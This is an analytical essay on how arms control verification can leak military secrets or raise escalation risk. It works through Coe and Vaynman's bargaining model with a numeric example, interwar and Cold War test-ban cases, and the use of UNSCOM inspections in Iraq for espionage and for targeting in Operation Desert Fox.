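# When Arms Control Monitoring Creates Security and Escalation Risks

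## What verification is for and how it can make states less safe

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its banned weapons. The inspectors, from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), worked there for seven years. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq. A month later, the defence analyst William Arkin (1999) reported in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that the inspectors' folders on particular buildings had become the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to find their targets. He relied on the target list and on exchanges with almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts, so his claim is not an established fact.

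Arms control is the attempt by rival states to limit or ban weapons by agreement. States sign such agreements to escape the cost and danger of an arms race, but they may fear that a rival will cheat while they comply, leaving them weaker than if they had signed nothing. Verification is meant to address that fear. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three purposes for it: detecting cheating, deterring it by making discovery likely, and letting states that comply show that they do. The usual standard is a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

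Monitoring creates risks because information about weapons has more than one use. UNIDIR accepts that inspectors will inevitably gather some information unrelated to the agreement. For example, a team that visits a base to look at one weapon will see others on the way in. Specialists use the term "collateral information" for anything a monitor learns beyond whether a party is keeping the agreement. Even information that does bear on the agreement, such as where the missiles are, may be as useful for military planning as for checking compliance.

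### The basic terms

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state or company is doing. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, a seismometer monitors a test site by recording a tremor under it, and a government verifies compliance by judging whether the tremor was a nuclear explosion that broke a treaty. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes the steps in between. Analysts sort the raw data, check sources against one another and build up a picture, and political leaders then decide whether it amounts to a violation. Many writers, including UNIDIR, use "verification" for the whole process. This section separates the two terms because a secret can leak while someone is collecting information, and a false accusation can arise later, when someone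 is judging it.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. The standard example is a reconnaissance satellite photographing missile silos. According to Garwin and Sagdeev, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set the precedent when the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged in it that such means were acceptable and promised not to interfere with them. In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit places that the inspected party has agreed to open. In the first 11 months of New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in February 2011, American inspectors made 16 such visits in Russia and Russian inspectors made 17 in the United States. As the Congressional Research Service points out, both countries would run their satellites with or without a treaty, whereas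 on-site inspections take place only because a treaty provides for them. This difference matters for any argument about harm.

Counterforce is attack on an opponent's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, such as a strike on a missile silo rather than a city. Survivability is a force's ability to withstand a first strike and still retaliate. A missile submarine is survivable as long as nobody can find it. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), describe three ways states protect their nuclear forces: hardening (reinforced silos and bunkers), concealment (moving and hiding the weapons) and redundancy (having many weapons of different kinds). By their estimate, a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If hardening protects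 less than it did, concealment matters more, and so does anything that helps an opponent find the weapons.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack can itself be a reason to attack. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) gives examples of states responding to that fear with steps well short of war. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersal protects the bombers, but the other side may read it as preparation for an attack.

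*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) reduces the problem to a comparison between how badly a state would fare if it struck first and how badly it might fare if it waited and was perhaps struck. Acton considers such models useful but narrow because they leave out panic, bad advice and misperception. Monitoring can change either the calculation or the perception, and can make striking first look more or less attractive. A photograph of the other side's bombers parked as usual makes waiting look safer, while one that reveals where its mobile missiles are hidden makes striking look more promising. If the missiles' owner knows that the second photograph exists, it also has a reason to act quickly.

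### Three different claims about harm

People who say monitoring is dangerous may mean that it prevented an agreement, that it damaged an agreement already in force, or that it made an attack or escalation more likely. They need different evidence for each claim.

Where monitoring prevented an agreement, the harm is an arms race that continued. The prospect of inspection was enough to cause this, even if no inspection ever took place. Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a formal model of the problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* and find an example in the disarmament talks between the two world wars. Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly to hide that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The evidence for this kind of claim lies in cabinet papers and negotiating records, but it is difficult to show that fear of exposure was the real obstacle and not a respectable excuse.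 Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the monitoring problem itself produces the domestic quarrel, because neither state will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

An agreement already in force can suffer because the parties stop trusting the monitors or stop letting them in. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, described such strains inside UNSCOM after it adopted an American eavesdropping system to which only a handful of people from four countries had full access. To show that monitoring damaged an agreement, one needs evidence that cooperation declined after the monitoring went wrong and because of it. Governments that already want to be rid of inspectors welcome a grievance, so a complaint about spying may be accurate and still not be the reason the inspectors had to leave.

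The claim that monitoring made an attack more likely is the most serious of the three and the hardest to prove. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that monitoring made an attack more effective. If Arkin's sources were right, the attackers used the inspectors' folders to decide where to aim, but Washington and London might have attacked without them. A government that expects an attack to work has more reason to order it, so better targeting information could also have made an attack more likely. Showing that this happened requires evidence about the decision to attack as well as about the targeting.

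### Four routes to harm

Monitoring most directly makes a state less safe when what inspectors learn reaches an attacker or a spy. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, distinguishes two forms of this risk. In the first, the information that proves compliance is itself dangerous. To show that a weapon is absent from its military bases, a state has to reveal where the bases are, and an attacker could use that list to choose targets. Vaynman believes this problem cannot be fixed. In the second, the danger comes from incidental information, such as what an inspector sees while arriving or leaving, or even dust carried away on their shoes. A host can reduce this risk by covering equipment with shrouds, switching off computers and keeping visitors to agreed areas. Hosts have had reason to take such precautions, because American and Soviet inspection teams, Vaynman writes, routinely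 had an intelligence component, and each government quietly tolerated the other's.

Arms control poses a problem for forces that survive by hiding, because an agreement that limits them requires somebody to count them, and counting usually involves finding them. In 1991 the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made such searches much more promising, and that treaties which cut only nuclear weapons add to the danger by leaving fewer targets for an attacker to destroy. But their argument is mostly about military technology, and states build these sensors for their own reasons. A treaty adds only the knowledge that comes from declarations, visits and rules that keep weapons in view. That knowledge is useful to an attacker until it goes out of date,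 which takes decades for the position of a silo but may take less than a day for that of a missile truck.

Monitoring can also cause harm without a spy or a planned attack, when nobody can interpret the results with confidence. The Congressional Research Service warned Congress that some uncertainty will always remain after analysis, and that treaty language sometimes fails to settle whether an activity is allowed. A study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that Soviet and American negotiators had defined missile types and radars in great detail but had left "national technical means" open to each side's interpretation, which its author thought virtually certain to cause friction. Friendly states can discuss a doubtful result by telephone, but UNIDIR notes that between enemies even a small or unintentional breach can look dangerous. False reassurance also does damage,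 when a state that is cheating uses a clean inspection record to lull the others.

Finally, the monitoring system may itself be attacked or used for spying. Some of the satellites that states use for monitoring also give warning of attack. RAND lists the vulnerability of such space assets, along with cyber espionage, among the factors that could add pressure to escalate in a crisis between the United States and Russia. A country that loses a warning satellite at a tense moment can't be sure whether the cause was a malfunction, an attempt to hide a treaty violation or the start of a war. Inspections carry a different risk, because the inspected state has to admit foreign people and equipment, and some of the equipment may do more than the host agreed to. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, cited American and UN officials in reporting that the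 United States had used the inspections to listen to coded Iraqi radio traffic, through equipment that inspectors had secretly installed.

The ways verification can make states less safe are often connected. A spy who comes in with the inspection equipment may collect coordinates that an air force later uses for targeting. A host state that suspects this may start turning inspectors away, which leaves gaps in the record that look like cheating.

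### What would have happened without the monitoring?

A bad outcome that follows monitoring is weak evidence that the monitoring caused it, since states tend to ask for monitoring where relations are already poor. Judging whether monitoring did harm requires estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose a treaty obliges a country to list its airfields, and an enemy later bombs them. The list probably made no difference, because runways are large and don't move, and the enemy's satellites had very likely photographed them all already. The case against monitoring is much stronger if inspectors walked through a compound and noted which security unit occupied which building, because no satellite could have supplied that information. Even when all the surrounding facts are on record, the estimate of what would have happened is still an inference and deserves less confidence than those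 facts.

The remedy depends on where the harm came from. It may have come from the technology, if any honest user of the same sensor would have learned the same dangerous thing. That calls for a redesigned sensor, or a treaty that requires less of it. The harm may have come from misuse, if someone diverted the information or the access to a purpose the host had never accepted. That calls for rules about who the inspectors are, whom they answer to and what they may carry. Or it may have come from an existing conflict that would have caused harm in some other way, in which case better inspection procedures would have changed very little.

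On the last possibility, Acton quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that "[c]risis instability can interact with political conflict" and that arms controllers never expected it to produce a war by itself. The same is presumably true of monitoring, which makes it hard to tell how much of the blame belongs to each. Scholars and analysts disagree about Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security, he would have had no reason to obstruct them and the 2003 war would not have happened. An analysis from the Washington Institute instead emphasizes Iraq's refusal to let the inspectors do the job as the Security Council had intended, and the unwillingness of the Council and the United States to take up the removal of the regime.

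Asking what would happen without monitoring also means considering the benefits that would be lost. When the older START treaty was about to expire in 2009, Senator Jon Kyl warned that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces, and that Russia would lose its information about American ones. Governments that lose such a source still make estimates, but with less evidence.

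## The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and if both sides build at the same pace, neither gains an advantage. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mostly to problems with monitoring.

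### Why fear of cheating is not the whole answer

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that states expect their rivals to cheat in secret, is incomplete. Fear of cheating gives states a reason to want monitoring, so it doesn't explain why they so often refuse it. A government can't prove that its intentions are good, but it can let the other side inspect its factories and missiles to show that it isn't building weapons. If the inspectors can see enough, they will notice a violation at once and their own government can respond, so neither side has to trust the other.

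One theory is that states refuse arms inspections because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The inspector's government can promise not to use that knowledge, but it may have good reason to break the promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The state facing inspection expects this and restricts access. Its rival then can't rule out cheating, so it builds more weapons or attacks, and the two sides never sign a deal that would have left both better off.

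How much an inspection reveals depends on what the agreement limits and on the country being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Visits to civilian firms in a country with a free press reveal little that was secret, but where the army owns the plants and the government controls the news, they could expose corruption or dissent in the ranks.

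### Who moves when

Coe and Vaynman model this argument as a game between two states. State B may arm, and state A wants to stop it from arming. In each period, they bargain over a set of disputed issues.

At the start of each period, A can take a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up, which ends the game. Otherwise, A offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in weapons. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is immediately public and strengthens B's bargaining position from then on. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ before the next period.

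Opening to monitoring raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. The trade-off comes entirely from this second effect. Without a deal, B stays closed and arms whenever it gets the chance. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that B stays closed to keep A from learning how to fight it more effectively, not to hide its arming, which A already expects.

In a deal, A offers B a better share and B agrees not to arm. When B is open to monitoring, such a deal has to meet two conditions, which Coe and Vaynman state as their Proposition 3. In simplified notation, monitoring is good enough to deter cheating if

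δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here δ is the value today of a payoff one period away, N is what B can expect once it is armed, and P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. S is the surplus, the value that peace creates beyond what the two sides would get if the deal collapsed into punishment. The left side is the chance that B's cheating is discovered, multiplied by the most B can then lose, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

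The deal is secure enough for B if

1 + δE − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is what A would get by exploiting the access and starting a conflict while B is open. C is what B can expect if it has closed itself again but has not yet armed. The right side is the total value of everything the two states have to divide, now and later. A can abandon the deal by attacking with what it has learned, and B can abandon it by expelling the monitors and starting to arm. The deal has to give each state at least what it would get by abandoning it. If E and C add up to more than the total, no division of the issues can satisfy both states.

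Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempted B is to cheat. B can make itself transparent enough for A to detect almost any attempt to cheat, without harming its own security. In their appendix, they let both states arm and monitor each other, and reach much the same results.

### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.9, so everything in dispute is worth 10 in total. B's investment in arms costs 0.1 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Once armed, B can expect 8. If B stays closed to monitoring, A can detect nothing, and a conflict would give A 5 and B 2 and destroy the remaining 3. If B opens to monitoring, A gets a detection rate of τ, but a conflict would then give A 5 + sτ and B 2 − sτ. The larger s is, the more B loses in a conflict at a given detection rate.

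Without a deal, these two states fight. B could expect about 5.57 from trying to arm until it succeeded, and A would get 5 from fighting now. Together, these exceed the 9.73 left to share in peace after deducting B's spending on its attempts. So C, B's value after a collapse, is 2. A deal without monitoring also fails, because the temptation to cheat (1.52) exceeds the expected penalty (0.81).

Now let s be 2 and the detection rate 0.6. In a conflict, A would get 6.2 and B 0.8, which leaves a surplus of 3.

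- Deterring cheating: the penalty is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) × 3 = 1.94. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 0.8) − 0.1 = 1.84. B is better off complying.
- Keeping B secure: 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) = 9.90. This is just under 10, so A is willing to keep the deal too.

At a detection rate of 0.7 the second sum comes to 10.08 and the deal fails, although A can now see more. Repeating the calculation for other values of s gives these ranges:

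| What monitoring gives away (s) | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe for B | Rates that allow a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | no limit | 0.38 and above |
| 1 | 0.44 | no limit | 0.44 and above |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 4 | above the safe rate | 0.33 | none |

The lowest useful rate rises with s because a state that could do well in a conflict will concede less in return for B's compliance. When s is 4, no rate is both useful and safe. At the highest safe rate, the penalty for cheating is 1.43, which is less than the temptation of 1.87.

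Nobody can measure s for a real inspection, so Coe and Vaynman test the theory against what officials believed at the time, as far as the records show.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited their large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, neither of which provided for inspections. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each side could observe on its own. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought a large one would be obvious.

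Armies and air forces were much harder to judge from outside. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have reduced much of this uncertainty. The British and the French both believed that the Allies' close supervision of German disarmament after the First World War had worked. France wanted inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces.

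Britain refused, and the reasons recorded in its Cabinet papers fit the theory. The Admiralty wanted to hide depleted stocks, and ministers worried about the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack. If inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would see that the guarantee was worth little. The United States had a more direct military worry, that inspections would show Japan the state of American defences in the Philippines.

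The British case only partly fits the model, in which the monitor uses what it learns against the state it has inspected. British ministers feared losing the confidence of a friendly country at least as much. The secret was still too dangerous to reveal, but the damage would have come from a weakened alliance rather than a French attack.

A rival explanation is that governments chose to limit weapons suited to attack and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence of this in conference transcripts and in British and American internal discussions, and found little. States argued about which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive. Still, warships differed from aircraft in cost and building time as well as in visibility, so the comparison can't show that monitoring alone explains the different outcomes. The naval treaties were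 also easy to monitor, yet they held down competition in large warships only until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them after political changes at home.

### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections.

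The outcome is what one would expect if Washington required more inspections than Moscow considered safe. According to a 1963 paper written for the American arms control agency and cited by Coe and Vaynman, Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would collect information for a strike on Soviet forces. A lesser worry was that the inspectors would form an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. Moscow had accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when no Soviet military secrets were at stake, so it did not object to inspection as such.

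This evidence is weaker than the British Cabinet papers, because it shows what American analysts thought Soviet leaders feared. It also isn't obvious that, if Moscow could tolerate three visits a year, four more would have given away much more. They might have, since the two sides had not settled how the inspections would work. But Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either figure. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, which a government can make with its domestic critics in mind.

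### How new technology changes the trade-off

A year after the 1963 treaty, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. In 1972 the two countries agreed in SALT I to cap missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to reconnaissance satellites, which could reliably count silos. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellite photographs didn't show the missiles inside. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers, an obstacle that had shrunk by the 1970s.

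Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* examines three effects that each newer technology might have. One is on unilateral monitoring, meaning what a state can observe without the other side's consent. A state that can observe more this way can make more agreements that need no inspections.

Hosts also need what has been called "demonstrable control over information", the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to check that the limit holds. A fixed camera gives the host a lot of this control because both sides can agree on its resolution and field of view. A human inspector gives the host less. The host can choose the route and confiscate the inspector's notes, but can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what they remember. The most capable equipment may give the host the least control, since proving that it collects only the agreed data could require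 revealing secret technology.

The remaining effect is on concealment, which can help or hurt. If a state gets better at hiding banned weapons, its rival has to demand more intrusive inspections, but a state that can better hide its other secrets has less to fear from inspectors. Vaynman suspects that most new methods of concealment would have both effects.

Vaynman is most optimistic about small satellites. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 satellites weighing between 1 and 10 kilograms were in operation, most of them owned by companies and universities. These satellites let more states watch more places more often. Because anyone can buy commercial images, a government can also use them to accuse a cheater in public without exposing its own spy satellites. A cheater can study the same images to build better decoys, but on balance she expects small satellites to make agreements more likely.

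In her view, drones are useful when a state monitors another unilaterally but cause problems when they are used under a treaty. A drone can circle over one spot for hours and take sharper pictures than a satellite. But it can also leave its agreed route, and its owner would have to disclose sensitive details of the aircraft and its software to prove that it hadn't.

Vaynman is most pessimistic about AI, which *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* rates as likely to make agreements harder to reach. AI can search satellite images and seismic records far faster than human analysts, which should help with agreements that rely on unilateral monitoring. But a host may no longer know what to cover up before an inspection, because an AI system could combine harmless-looking details into valuable intelligence. The monitoring state won't want to reveal its algorithms and may not fully understand them.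 AI can also produce fake images that hide violations. Vaynman wrote in 2021, and her examples of AI systems making strange mistakes may not apply to current ones. Her point about the host losing control over what it reveals doesn't depend on those mistakes, since a more capable system gives the host more to worry about. As one remedy, she suggests that rivals build the monitoring tools together from the start, so that both know what the tools can do.

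### Telling weapons from civilian goods

The technology being controlled matters as much as the tool used to monitor it. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that identifies two relevant properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspection would reveal.

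A missile in a silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses, so a limit on it can be monitored with little intrusion and little risk of exposing sensitive information. This is another reason SALT I succeeded. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade, the missiles were going into silos while the space rockets still flew from open pads, which made the two much easier to tell apart, regardless of satellite quality.

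It is hard to tell from outside whether a uranium enrichment plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants tend to stand apart from the rest of a country's military and industry, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. That helps explain why many states have accepted nuclear safeguards. Warships, by contrast, are easy to recognise, but a visit to a naval yard could expose a great deal. The interwar powers avoided this problem by watching from a distance.

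Arms control has the worst prospects for technologies that are in use almost everywhere and whose military uses are hard to recognise. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may be in a building that also holds valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, although Daley adds that disputes over export controls and biodefence also helped to block one. Talks on anti-satellite weapons ran into a similar difficulty in the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

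### Where the theory is open to challenge

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A may miss B's cheating but never accuses B wrongly. They say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their results broadly intact, though a higher one would make deals harder to sustain. The assumption deserves more attention than a footnote, because a single detection leads to war in the worked example. If honest behaviour set off an alarm in 5 percent of periods, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten periods would be about 40 percent. Real governments can ask questions or request another visit before they act. The model leaves out this step, so it can't be used to estimate how much a good procedure for handling doubtful evidence would help.

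Other scholars, among them Nancy Gallagher, blame domestic politics, and Coe and Vaynman reply that the domestic factions disagree because of the trade-off. That may be true of sceptics who sincerely want better evidence, but not of opponents who dislike the treaty itself and would raise their demands each time the other side met them. According to the appendix, American officials also sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted at home, expecting Moscow to refuse and give them the moral high ground. The failure of such a proposal is weak evidence of what either side considered safe.

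The theory also treats a state's own surveillance as harmless to an agreement, because the satellites would be overhead with or without a treaty. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, since a treaty can change what the satellites can observe. A promise not to hide weapons from satellites makes the other side's intelligence work easier, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concedes that such promises may have created some indirect risk when satellites were scarce. Surveillance can also cause a crisis. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and the two countries disputed whether it had been in Iranian airspace. The flight was not part of an arms control agreement, but a future agreement that relied on such flights would work only if both governments tolerated them.

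## Iraq, 1991–1998: inspections used for espionage and targeting

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state that admits monitors may give the monitors' governments the means to attack it. Iraq is the best-known case of a foreign government exploiting inspections this way, although the people involved disagree about how much that government gained. The UN Security Council imposed the inspections on Iraq as a condition of the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War, whereas the states in the theory bargain for an agreement.

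### How UNSCOM worked

Resolution 687, passed on 3 April 1991, banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM dealt with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the nuclear one. Economic sanctions were to stay until Iraq had disarmed. Charles Duelfer, who was UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, explains in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that the burden of proof lay with Iraq, which had to declare everything while the inspectors checked whether its account was complete.

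UNSCOM had a staff of about 200 people and borrowed most of its technical means from governments. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew and gave it satellite photographs. UNSCOM also installed cameras, and its remote monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad almost as they were taken.

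The inspectors were formally allowed to go anywhere without warning, but they had to announce their flights so that Iraqi air defences wouldn't shoot them down, and Iraqi watchers who saw them leave the office could radio ahead. Duelfer estimates that perhaps a handful of the hundreds of "no notice" inspections truly surprised Iraq.

### Why the hidden weapons led to Saddam's bodyguards

Iraq at first declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes and tried to hide its nuclear and biological ones. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated these programmes after the 2003 invasion, the Special Republican Guard concealed missiles, documents and equipment for enriching uranium, and officers of the Special Security Organization passed on the orders. Both bodies also protected Saddam Hussein.

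The career of Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, helps explain the overlap. He began in Saddam's personal security detail, became head of the Special Security Organization in 1983, and took charge of military industry, including the weapons programmes, in 1987. Saddam presumably gave his most dangerous secrets to the few people he already trusted to protect him.

In July 1991, after the inspections proved more thorough than he had expected, Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq kept no adequate record of the destruction. It now had much less to hide, but it could not prove this without admitting that it had lied, and often could not prove it even then.

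Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told his debriefers about the concealment system. Iraq quickly led inspectors to boxes of weapons documents on a chicken farm he owned. UNSCOM responded by investigating the concealment system as well as the weapons, and asked to see more military sites and presidential palaces. This investigation required learning how Saddam's guards were organised, where they worked and how they communicated, which anyone planning to kill or overthrow him would also have wanted to know.

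### The interception UNSCOM knew about

The inspectors wanted to listen to the security units as they moved material ahead of a search. According to TIME, the American inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply radio scanners, which team members carried in backpacks. The operation, code-named Shake the Tree, picked up low-powered radio traffic. British analysts worked through thousands of hours of recordings, about 99 percent of which were useless.

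By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders feared that Iraqi guards would search an inspector and find the equipment. In March 1998, American military intelligence officers who had entered Iraq on an UNSCOM team installed automatic devices instead. The devices used a satellite link to send what they picked up to the National Security Agency in Maryland, where computers searched it for key words.

UNSCOM's leaders had approved the operation, but the new equipment left the United States in control of the recordings. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington gave Duelfer and the chairman, Richard Butler, the portion relevant to disarmament and kept other material. In January 1999, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. Officials argued that Iraq alone was to blame if the organizations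 guarding its weapons also guarded the regime.

### The hidden channel in the camera relays

In a March Washington Post article, Gellman (1999) reported on a separate American operation that UNSCOM had neither approved nor benefited from. He wrote that the technicians who installed the camera relays in 1996 were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relay stations. The antennas picked up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. These were ordinary military communications, useful to American war planners but of little relevance to banned weapons. One inspector told him that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

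A US official told Gellman that Washington wanted access that did not depend on a multinational body. Gellman reported that the government had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely enough to go ahead. It decided not to tell Butler or his predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus. Gellman's sources said that the CIA did notify Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere.

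The evidence for this channel is weaker than the evidence for Shake the Tree. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous government employees, and American spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny the report. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But Gellman also reported that UNSCOM's own technicians had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2 planes passed overhead, and that an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed encrypted transmissions and suspected an American operation. These details make the story more plausible, but they come from the same article, so they don't independently confirm it.

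### Operation Desert Fox

Iraq stopped inspections in the summer of 1998 and then blocked monitoring as well, and that autumn Washington and London began preparing to attack. They called off a strike in November after Iraq promised full cooperation. On 15 December, Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq had not kept its promise, but the IAEA said Iraq had cooperated enough for it to do its work. According to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*, the two governments had already ordered the attack on 13 December, expecting a negative report. News reports citing Russian, Chinese and UN officials accused Butler of helping the Americans, which he denied.

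The bombing, called Operation Desert Fox, began on 16 December and lasted 70 hours. American and British forces used about 415 cruise missiles and flew some 650 sorties. Their declared aim was to reduce Iraq's ability to make and use banned weapons and to threaten its neighbours. Arkin's breakdown of the targets, published with his article and based on American military data, shows that few were weapons production sites.

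| Type of target | On the list | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces, party and intelligence headquarters, and broadcasting | 20 | 18 |
| "WMD security": headquarters and barracks of the security services and the Special Republican Guard | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons research and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic (an oil refinery) | 1 | 1 |
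| Total | 100 | 87 |

About one target in eight was a weapons site, and nearly one in five belonged to the security services. Counting palaces, command sites and the Republican Guard as part of the regime's protection raises that second share to nearly half. Arkin himself classified 13 targets as weapons sites and 49 as regime targets. *Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino 2005) gives slightly different totals, with 97 sites struck, 11 of them weapons plants.

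The Pentagon could defend the "WMD security" label because these units had hidden weapons, but the strikes under that label also targeted the people who kept Saddam in power. When President Clinton announced the strikes, he said the best way to end the threat was "with a new Iraqi government".

### Did the inspections help choose the targets?

Arkin claims that pilots' target folders were developed from the inspectors' files. This is plausible because the 1998 target list was so specific. It included the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions, the security organisation's computer centre and the office of Saddam's chief of staff. Coalition aircraft had hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection in 1991, but by Arkin's count such places made up a fifth of the targets in 1998. Sources in the office of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, also told newspapers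 that information from UNSCOM had helped with the targeting. Conversino agrees that the planners benefited from it, but he is not a fully independent source because he draws on Arkin for much of his account of the target list.

American officials told TIME that the contribution was small. The United States was already spying on Iraq by every means it had, and a senior intelligence official said the new information had "helped us only moderately". The officials had an obvious reason to play it down. Some of the accusers may have had a reason to exaggerate, because the Clinton administration believed people close to Annan wanted to get rid of Butler.

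The two claims partly concern different material, since the officials meant recordings from the listening devices and Arkin meant folders that inspectors had compiled to search particular buildings. The recordings could have added little while the folders added a great deal. American and British pilots already knew the air defences, a third of the list, from years of patrolling the no-fly zones, so neither source was needed to find them. The inspections could have helped most with the 18 security sites and 12 weapons sites, and perhaps with some command posts. That makes 30 to 50 targets at most, and other intelligence would have located some of them anyway.

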